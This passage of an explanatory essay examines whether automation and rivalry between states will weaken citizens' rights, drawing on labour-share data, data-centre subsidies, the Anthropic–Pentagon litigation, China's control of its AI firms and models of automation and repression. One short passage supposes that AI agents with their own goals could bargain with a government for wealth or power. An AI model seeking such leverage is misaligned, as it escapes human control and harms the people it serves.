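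Relying on voters to use their political rights to secure their welfare is somewhat circular, because those rights may become less secure as the people who hold them become less useful. The record of established democracies that found oil is the best reason to think these rights would survive anyway.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human labour will lose its value. Even if AI is better at everything, it may not have the capacity to do all the valuable work. Employers would then hire people for some tasks to free AI for more valuable ones, and wages could be very high. This is possible, but it would raise people's incomes more than their bargaining power. If human work made up 2 per cent of a very large economy, everyone might be well paid, but a general strike would reduce the state's output by only about 2 per cent.

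### How much of this had happened by late 2026

American workers' share of business income fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). It fell further in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent in three months (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Business Sector*, 2026). *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the American labour share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, but on this measure it is no longer stable.

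Most of the fall in US workers' share of national income came too early for AI to have caused it. The share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

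In the model of state power above, with the same invented numbers, lowering the labour weight from 0.639 to 0.528 reduces the gain from protecting rights from about 17 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the American labour share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would take more than sixty years to reach the model's threshold of about 0.26, but AI could make it fall much faster.

Jobs have changed less than the labour share might suggest. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in a November 2026 speech that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). He saw evidence that AI was adding jobs in places, but thought it was starting to replace workers in some sectors, especially the younger and less experienced. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had already found signs of this in payroll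 records. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 had dropped by more than a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Economists still disagree about how much of that drop AI caused.

Tax revenue has changed least. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about half of its revenue from individual income tax and about a third from payroll taxes, according to the Treasury. Corporate income tax brought in a little under a tenth. Investors and business owners pay some of the individual income tax, so labour's share of revenue is lower than the two larger taxes combined. Corporate profits are also growing quickly, by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and corporate tax may grow with them. For now, though, the federal government still gets most of its revenue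 from people who work.

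## What states now compete for and whether AI firms' leverage helps citizens

The US and many other governments already compete for data centres that employ very few people. Their offers in 2025 and 2026 show how much they will give for AI and what they want in return. Kings once conceded protections to merchants who could move their money abroad. AI companies might be able to win similar concessions today, and citizens would benefit if the concessions covered them too.

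### What governments have offered

Some of the largest deals involve Persian Gulf states. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The United States offered access to advanced American chips, which need an export licence. The Emirates offered land, energy and money, and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi state-owned Humain.

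The buyers had to accept security and reporting rules meant mainly to keep the chips away from China. Neither government announced any condition about the rights of people in the Emirates, where political parties are illegal. The size of the workforce did not matter much either. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, observes that American firms build data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers.

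Other governments have offered money, tax relief or faster decisions:

| Government | What it offered | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Public money for "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The plan of April 2025 was for up to five. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, for about €30 billion | Private investors to supply most of the money |
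| Virginia | No sales tax on servers and other equipment | At least $150 million of investment and, in most places, 50 well-paid jobs |
| India | No income tax until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres | Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian company |
| Britain | "AI growth zones" with faster planning decisions, help with grid connections and, from April 2027, up to £24 off each megawatt-hour of electricity in Scotland | Sites that can reach at least 500 megawatts |

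None of these conditions concerns citizens' rights. This is not very surprising in Europe and Virginia, where courts, elections and privacy laws already apply to data centres as they do to any other business, so governments don't need to write rights into a subsidy.

Virginia's tax break for data centres requires as little as one job for every $3 million of investment, so the state is plainly not giving up the tax for jobs alone. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten American states were each losing more than $100 million a year to tax breaks for data centres. Britain promised £5 million per zone for local businesses and skills, which helps residents a little but gives them no new rights.

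In a few cases the competition has slightly reduced what citizens can do. Since January 2026, developers of large data centres in England have been able to ask a government minister, instead of the local council, to decide their application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. Both changes are modest and voters could reverse them, but they fit the prediction that governments afraid of falling behind would start to treat some protections as obstacles to investment.

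### Why the owners of AI can threaten to leave

Capital moves more easily than workers do, because people care much more about where they live than about where their investments are. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital at lower rates than income from work. They expect full automation to widen the difference, partly because an investor can move capital without moving any machines, by building the next ones somewhere else.

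How quickly this works depends on how fast capital grows. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If she earns 5 per cent a year and reinvests it, she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At a return of 30 per cent it takes about a year and a half, and at 100 per cent less than a year. She can shift her capital more easily still if her equipment wears out or goes out of date quickly, since she can choose not to replace it in the high-tax country.

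Today a factory also has to be near people who can run it. Trammell and Patel point out that robots would remove this restriction, so factories could be built in places with few or uneducated inhabitants. They add that some capital might eventually operate in international waters or in space, where no country could easily tax it.

The effect on public revenue can be large even if only some of the capital leaves. Suppose AI companies earn 100 in a country that taxes them at 10 per cent, and the government doubles the rate to pay for a basic income. If a fifth of the business leaves, revenue rises from 10 to 16. If three fifths leave, revenue falls from 10 to 8.

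Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for AI. Studies of wealth taxes give some reason to doubt that owners would leave in large numbers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses an estimate that each extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 per cent. But those people had to move themselves, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre abroad while its owners stay at home.

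Countries could stop undercutting each other by agreeing on a common tax. Trammell and Patel consider a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation, and they expect it to be harder to achieve then than now. Tax havens today have small economies because they have small populations, so larger countries can punish them easily. If machines did the work, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow the others until it was too strong for them to punish.

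Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes this reasoning. He finds that the debate conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a tax. If capital can leave freely, a small country's tax on it falls on whatever cannot leave, because investors stay only if they earn as much as they would elsewhere. In the past the tax fell mostly on workers, through lower wages, but in an automated economy it would fall mostly on land and natural resources. A government could tax land and resources directly without driving anything abroad, but they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel.

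A government can also tax AI where people use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favour this because AI companies can otherwise assign their software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record the profit there. A surcharge on each sale would apply wherever the model runs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, however, finds that in a country that imports its AI, token, robot and corporate taxes largely miss the profit that goes to foreign owners. A levy on the companies' local revenue and a tax on licence fees leaving the country both capture some of that profit.

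A country can lose the competition for data centres and still tax AI, because AI's customers are much less mobile than its servers. This secures a minimum level of public revenue, though possibly a low one. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses. If most consumers lived on a basic income, the tax would take back some of the money the government paid them.

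Rivalry also complicates taxes on AI use. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports several American proposals from 2025 and 2026, including a 10 per cent surcharge on tokens to benefit displaced workers. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objected that such a tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive. His objection is strong if the tax covers only American providers, but much weaker if it also covers foreign models sold in the United States.

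### What ties AI firms down

The threat to leave is weaker than this theory suggests. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe how AI firms can use the possibility of relocation to deter strict oversight, but they also list ways governments can respond. The most basic is to deny a firm electricity. They cite a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their use in the mid-2020s. A company that needs large amounts of power has a limited choice of places to relocate, and it cannot move a finished data centre.

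Firms' dependence on advanced chips also restrains them. Very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, and the United States decides which countries may buy those covered by its export rules. An American firm that wanted to move abroad to escape American regulation would need its own government's permission to equip its new location with those chips. A state can also use security law against a firm at home by restricting its exports, excluding it from contracts or forcing it to supply the military.

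These restraints help some governments much more than others. The United States and China can hold on to their AI firms because they control the chips, the market or the law that the firms depend on. Singapore has far less of this control. Singh and Reuel think its dependence on the technology industry, which produced 17.7 per cent of national output in 2024, gives global companies leverage over it. In the formula based on Bates and Lien's work, AI may raise the wealth at stake everywhere, but a great power can use its laws to limit the fraction that could escape.

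A great power may still not be able to do what it likes with its firms. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) describes the American arrangement as "mutual capture". The government needs a handful of companies to stay ahead of its rivals, and the companies need its subsidies and protection. The government's dependence gives the companies some leverage even if they never leave, because they can withhold effort or refuse certain work.

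### Which of a firm's protections reach other people

AI companies want many of the things that eighteenth-century merchants wanted. They spend billions of dollars on buildings that a government could seize, and they need courts that will enforce contracts against powerful opponents. A government can provide most of these protections to everyone or only to the companies.

| What a firm wants | As a general right | As a special privilege |
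|---|---|---|
| Safe property | A law that stops the state from seizing anyone's property without compensation | A treaty under which only foreign investors can take the state to arbitration |
| Reliable contracts | Independent courts for the whole country | A separate commercial court for one zone |
| Confidential data | A privacy law for every resident | A "data embassy", where foreign law protects foreign customers' data |
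| Freedom to object | Free speech and a fair hearing for all | Private access to ministers |
| Power, land and low taxes | Seldom available to everyone | Terms negotiated for each project |

The United Arab Emirates has gone a long way in giving companies special legal privileges. Abu Dhabi has a financial zone that applies English common law and has its own courts with foreign judges. A company there can get a fair hearing in a commercial dispute, but the country's ordinary criminal law, including its limits on speech, still applies to everyone. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow data embassies. If a company can get reliable courts in an enclave, it has no commercial reason to demand them for the rest of the population.

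Protections that companies win spread more easily to other people where the law makes it difficult to treat companies separately. An American court deciding whether officials may punish a company for its opinions has to apply the same constitutional text that protects a newspaper or a protester. Companies can therefore help maintain general rights in countries that already have them, even when they are only defending themselves, but they are much less likely to create such rights where none exist. Companies can also do business without ordinary people being able to vote.

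### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to use its position to protect citizens in general. It had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms let the military use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these two restrictions led to a confrontation.

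In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers. Agencies never had enough analysts to read millions of these records, but AI could turn them into a file on every person.

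The restrictions were weaker than the dispute over them might suggest, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or switch the model off, so it had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as indispensable rather than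 as a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

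### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers by telling contractors to boycott the company.

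Lin did not believe the official explanation that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and most of the record dated from after the public announcement. Two days after writing the memorandum, its author emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The other case went worse for Anthropic. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply-chain label while it considered the matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought the department had reasonably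 feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing some national-security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider boycott and the order to the rest of the government.

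The courts gave different weight to national security. In Washington, an armed conflict made the judges less willing to protect a company from the state, as one would expect if foreign threats weaken rights. Lin thought the sanctions had little to do with foreign threats. In her view, the government deprived the military of a model that its own secretary admired in order to make an example of a critic. If she was right, a ruler gave up some national strength to keep control at home, and more foreign rivalry might have discouraged him.

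### What citizens gained from it

The clearest gain is in free-speech law. Lin drew on earlier cases brought by or against a gun-rights group, a students' association and a church that picketed soldiers' funerals. Anthropic relied on rights that others had established, and future critics of the government can cite its victory. However, the ruling does not bind other courts, and a higher court could overturn it.

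The company also had help from people who cared more about the general right than about Anthropic's success. The Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling leaves other American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

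Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to President Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. Someone who does not support the sanctions can still share this worry. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him, and another chief executive might use the same leverage for worse purposes.

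Citizens gained much less on surveillance, the subject of the dispute. Neither court required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's restrictions, and Lin said the Pentagon remains free to choose another vendor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater".

A restriction in a supplier's contract protects the public only if every capable supplier insists on it. Suppose five suppliers could do the work and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five would refuse is about 3 per cent. Competition between suppliers undermines this kind of protection, much as competition between states undermines taxes on capital. A law against the surveillance would bind every supplier, as well as the government.

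An AI company's ordinary business does not reward it for protecting people from surveillance by a paying customer. Anthropic said that dropping the two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. If it acted on conviction, its conduct shows what a firm can do with its leverage when its leaders care about rights, but gives no reason to expect the same from its competitors.

Anthropic's leverage was real, and it grew when the company had something the government could not easily get elsewhere. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials had what the company called productive discussions about working together. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.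 Meanwhile, the government was arguing in court that it could not trust Anthropic. The government's new interest helped the company but did not restore the limits on surveillance.

Other governments noticed the dispute. The Financial Times reported in April that British officials had drafted proposals to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain, ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing. Anthropic was in much the same position as Gibbon's exile. Britain could offer it offices and investors but not an escape from American law, since most of the company's staff, customers and computing power were in the United States.

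The companies also negotiate with the government over rules that affect everybody. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These companies can negotiate directly with the White House, while a citizen who wants different terms has to go through Congress or the courts.

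### How Beijing controls its AI companies

Chinese companies are less able to refuse their government. According to Fortunato, China has removed the tension between the state's strategy and private technological power by leaving no meaningful separation, in strategic technology, between what the state wants and what companies do. Since 2017, Chinese law has required every organisation in China to assist the state's intelligence services. Rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must register many of these chatbots with the authorities before release. State funds also hold small stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of some large technology firms, and these stakes can come with a board seat.

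China's treatment of the entrepreneur Jack Ma is the closest parallel to Anthropic's dispute. In October 2020 he criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, an offering of about $34 billion by his payments company, Ant Group. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the internet company he had co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Regulators had genuine concerns about both companies, so it is unclear how much the speech mattered. Neither company sued, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company claiming that the state had punished it for its opinions would have had almost no chance of winning.

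Even so, competition with the United States has improved the position of Chinese technology companies. In February 2025, weeks after the start-up DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheap and capable AI model, Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder. That May a new law took effect that promises private businesses fair access to markets and better protection of their property. Beijing treated these companies better because it needed them to compete with Washington, much as the fragmentation thesis would predict. The law gave Chinese citizens no new right to criticise the government or vote it out.

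## Whether a ruler facing rivals still needs popular consent

A government that loses its people's consent can lose a war because of it. In February 1917, while Russia was fighting Germany, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison stopped firing on crowds protesting over bread and joined them. The tsar abdicated within days. Germany added to the unrest by letting the exiled revolutionary Lenin travel home across its territory, and by March 1918 Russia had left the war and signed away much of its western land.

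Protecting rights could still strengthen a state by securing popular consent, even when most citizens' labour no longer matters to its power. Unrest ties down troops, draft evasion leaves units short of men, and disloyal officials leak plans or ignore orders. These problems do more damage to a country with a strong enemy, so a ruler with rivals has more reason to keep people content. This holds even if people are unemployed, since they can still protest in the capital. But a ruler may be able to keep people quiet with money or fear instead of granting them rights.

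### When a threat of revolt wins rights

Twelve years earlier, in October 1905, the same tsar had promised civil liberties and an elected parliament. Russia had recently lost a war to Japan, and strikes were paralysing the country. By June 1907 the unrest had faded, and his government dissolved the parliament and rewrote the election law to favour landowners.

Goldstein and Salib's defence of democracy uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which rich rulers who fear a revolution are willing to share some wealth to avoid it. But the danger comes and goes, and the poor expect the payments to stop once it has passed, so they may revolt while they can. Giving them the vote makes a promise to keep sharing believable, because voters then set the taxes themselves, and the rich can take the vote back only with broad agreement or by a coup.

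People are therefore most likely to win rights when they can credibly threaten revolt now but expect to lose that power. If they could make the threat every year, the ruler could simply pay them every year instead. AI might make people more likely to win rights for a while, because those who expect machines to weaken their position for good have a strong reason to demand rights, and not just payments, while they can still bargain. Those rights would later have to survive without the threat of revolt, as the tsar's promises failed to do.

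### How automation changes the ruler's choice

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a society of capitalists, who own the machines, and workers, who live on wages. Either machines or workers can do any task. The state acts for the capitalists as a group, and they lose everything if a revolt succeeds.

Each worker decides separately whether to join a revolt, which succeeds only if enough others join too. Nobody knows exactly how many are enough, though everyone has a rough idea. A worker who stays at home keeps the wage w. One who joins pays a cost c whatever happens and gains b if the revolt succeeds. Someone who is exactly undecided must therefore think that the chance of success, multiplied by b, equals w + c. This undecided worker also has no idea how many others will join, and treats every turnout as equally likely. From these two facts, the probability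 that the government survives works out as

(w + c) / b

If the wage is 10, the cost 2 and the prize 20, the government has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. Automation lowers wages relative to profits, and the prize grows with profits because the rebels would seize them. If the wage falls to 6 and the prize rises to 32, the chance of survival drops to 25 per cent. Individual companies ignore this danger when they automate because one company's machines barely affect it.

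One of the state's three possible responses is to limit automation. Any increase in profits makes the owners richer but raises the prize for rebels in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. If the state has no other tool, it serves the owners best by choosing the level of automation that maximises wages, even though this reduces total output.

The state can also redistribute, by taxing incomes to pay for public services that people lose if they join a revolt. This lets it allow more automation than it could without redistribution, though still less than would maximise output. The third tool is repression, which costs a fixed share of output and keeps the risk of a successful revolt low however poor the workers are. A repressive state automates beyond the point that maximises output, because the extra automation shifts income from workers to owners.

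The main result is that automation and repression reinforce each other. As automation shrinks wages, the state has to redistribute more to prevent revolt, while repression still costs the same share of output. Repression therefore becomes relatively cheaper, and a state that represses can automate further.

The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations to show what this means once machines do everything. Under redistribution, the state taxes half of all income and has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, so the owners can expect 30 per cent of output. Under repression, the state has a 95 per cent chance of surviving.

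| Cost of repression, as a share of output | Owners' expected share if the state represses | Owners' expected share if it redistributes | Better for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 30% | Repression |
| 60% | 38% | 30% | Repression |
| 75% | 24% | 30% | Redistribution |

As capital accumulates, a society may redistribute permanently, repress from the start, or redistribute at first and switch to repression once it has enough machines. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it ends in repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. Letting companies invent new tasks for people does not change the point at which the state switches.

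The model excludes any threat so weak that redistribution could remove it altogether, and this exception may matter more than it seems. In the remaining cases, redistribution can be the better long-run choice for owners only if repression would cost them more than about half of output, and most countries' armies and police together cost less than a tenth. But rich democracies spend about a fifth of output on social programmes and face almost no risk of revolution. If a modest welfare state can end the danger, owners may prefer it to a police state, and the result is much less gloomy.

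An extension of the model starts with a democracy in which workers vote for the highest tax the state can collect. Owners overthrow the democracy once that tax would cost them more than repression. In a fully automated economy, if repression costs 10 per cent of output and fails 5 per cent of the time, owners prefer a coup to any tax above about 15 per cent. This assumes that owners can act together and hire an obedient army at a fixed price, but real coups depend on officers, soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part.

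### What a foreign rival would add to the model

*Automation and Repression* includes no foreign state or war, so the effect of rivalry has to be inferred. Rivalry would probably make limits on automation harder to keep, because they reduce output and a rival without them would pull ahead. The state would then have to choose between redistribution and repression.

Rivalry would also favour whichever policy, redistribution or repression, leaves more to invest. In the model's long run, redistribution leaves the owners half of output to save from, while repression leaves them everything except its own cost. In one of the paper's illustrations, where repression costs 65 per cent of output, capital would eventually grow by 10 per cent a year under redistribution and only 4 per cent under repression, yet the state represses because the owners are safer that way. A dangerous rival might lead such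 a state to redistribute instead. At a lower, more realistic cost of repression, however, the repressive state grows faster, and rivalry would push governments towards repression.

Foreign support for rebels has a less certain effect. It would make redistribution more attractive if it helped revolts succeed despite repression, but it would make repression more likely if it mainly increased what rebels stood to gain by winning. Even when a rival pushes a government towards redistribution, people in the model receive public services rather than the vote.

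### Oil states that paid their people

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) use British diplomatic records to reconstruct how fear of revolt made Oman's government generous. After oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the money. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people.

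A rebellion began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965, with help from leftist movements abroad. By 1970 it threatened to spread to the whole country, and the sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed his father with British support. Qaboos believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and clinics from 13 to 29. He also kept spending heavily on the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976.

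Eibl and Hertog then tested whether this pattern holds worldwide. They compared countries where a mass movement seriously threatened to take over the central government with similar countries that faced no such threat. In oil-rich states that faced one, access to health care and education became more equal over the following 15 years, and secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, or where the rebels wanted only to break away. The effect seems to come from left-wing movements, perhaps because they demand redistribution most clearly.

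Physical repression also rose in every group of countries. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a state either pays or represses, because repression alone reduces the risk of revolt as far as possible. Real oil states do both because they can afford to. Eibl and Hertog argue that their rulers prefer welfare to representative institutions because welfare costs them little and leaves them in control.

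A government with large revenues from AI could probably afford the same strategy. Oman's experience is encouraging in one respect, because its public services outlasted the rebellion by half a century. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes last partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to organise around. That risk would matter much less to a government that could stop people from organising.

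### Whether new weapons could help citizens

Goldstein and Salib think it is hard to say whether revolution will become less likely. New technology could help governments detect plots, but it could also arm citizens. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that highly destructive weapons may become so cheap that ordinary people can get them. Leaders might then have more to fear from the public than they do today.

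A ruler who fears citizens more might not give them more rights, though. A revolution needs many people, so a ruler can prevent one by satisfying most of them. An attack with an engineered virus might need only one or two people, and no government can satisfy everybody. The government would have a strong reason to watch everybody instead, and Bostrom considered intensive surveillance as a possible remedy. Cheap weapons would help citizens more if they were useful for resisting an army but not for killing many people at random. Small drones may come closer to this, but governments can buy far more of them than citizens can.

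Goldstein and Salib also point out that a government relying on AI agents to control its people might have to bargain with those agents if they had their own goals. A ruler might then have to share wealth or power, but mainly with the agents, and people would benefit only if the agents wanted them to.

### Soldiers and the vote

An army needs its soldiers' cooperation every day, whereas revolutions are rare. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay debated at length online, gives a common account of how this affected politics. In this account, guns, like iron weapons long before them, shifted the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men. Guns took it from armoured horsemen, whom aristocracies could provide more easily than democracies could. A knight in his castle could no longer reliably put down a peasant revolt or hold off Napoleon's mass army. The essay treats this as one of several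 explanations for modern democracy. Others are that people pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own, and that elections settle disputes that might otherwise become civil wars.

Some historical cases fit the military explanation. Revolutionary France gave poorer men the vote in 1792 while at war, as Tilly described. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. But one commenter on the essay objects that archers, pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, and democracy did not follow for centuries. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people during the Second World War and gave them no way to vote Stalin out.

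Another commenter thinks the important factor is a class of skilled fighters large enough to need a vote and organised enough to demand one, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. A third adds the Athenian fleet's rowers. This explanation fits the Soviet case better, because Stalin's soldiers had no independent organisation through which to bargain. Military service seems to have given people leverage that they could turn into rights only where they could act together.

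### Drones and manpower in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best current test of whether machines can replace soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes how Ukraine increasingly uses machines to hold its front line because it has too few men. Drones do much of the scouting and killing on both sides.

Yet drones have not ended the shortage, because soldiers still have to occupy the ground that drones can make deadly to cross. *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (Kullab, 2026) reports that some Ukrainian units are at half strength and that the army lacks the forces to take full advantage of what its drones achieve. A deputy commander near Pokrovsk told Kullab that his battalion barely had enough people and equipment to hold its sector, and that advancing would mean heavier losses.

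Russia also still relies on infantry. In late November 2026, its soldiers near Lyman were trying to slip through Ukrainian lines in groups of two to four, according to a Ukrainian brigade cited in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026). Small groups are harder for drones to hit. The same month, a Ukrainian drone commander claimed that Russia was sending mobilized men to the front in five to seven days because its losses exceeded its recruitment (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia now sends mobilized men to front in 5 to 7 days*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Russia's spending on recruitment also suggests that it badly needs men.

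Wartime governments can still need the public's consent in other ways. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence. Thousands of people protested, and parliament reversed the change nine days after the vote. Pressure from the European Union, which helps pay for Ukraine's defence, also mattered. The protesters were defending a protection they already had, in a country where people were used to demonstrating.

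### How Russia pays for soldiers

Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Since then it has relied mainly on volunteers, whom it attracts with cash. Kluge (2026), in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, estimates from regional budgets that about 327,000 people signed military contracts in the first eleven months of 2026. On 1 December the average regional signing bonus was 1.68 million roubles (roughly $21,000 at the January 2026 exchange rate), up 31 per cent in a year. The federal government adds 400,000 roubles.

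Kluge expects recruitment to cost more than 1 trillion roubles in 2026, including payments to recruiting agents. If November's pace continues, that is about 2.8 million roubles per recruit. In the regions Kluge tracks, spending was 28 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the estimated number of recruits nationwide was 12 per cent lower.

Russian army recruits have real bargaining power before they sign a contract, and the war has increased it. They have used it to get money and, since late 2024, to have debts of up to 10 million roubles written off, but they have not gained political rights. Russians can go to prison for criticising the army, and soldiers generally cannot leave when their contracts expire, because a 2022 decree extends the contracts until the mobilisation formally ends.

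Cash may be enough partly because armies now take a smaller share of the population. France had perhaps 750,000 men under arms in 1794, about one in 37 inhabitants. Vladimir Putin said in 2025 that Russia had around 700,000 troops at the front, about one in 200. A government that needs so few people can pay those who are willing to fight and leave everyone else alone. Granting rights to the whole country would be a much larger concession, and many of the people who gained them would never fight. If drones let armies shrink further, recruiting soldiers with money should become easier still.

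The payments can even come at other people's expense. The Irkutsk region had to cut health spending because of a budget deficit, according to CIT's *Mobilization in Russia for Jan. 7-11, 2026* (2026), and in January it raised its signing bonus from 1 million to 2.4 million roubles. There are also signs of limits to the payments. In early December the defence ministry proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 roubles but withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026). If Russia could no longer afford enough volunteers, it might have to offer something else, such as political freedom, but its record suggests that it would return to compulsion first.

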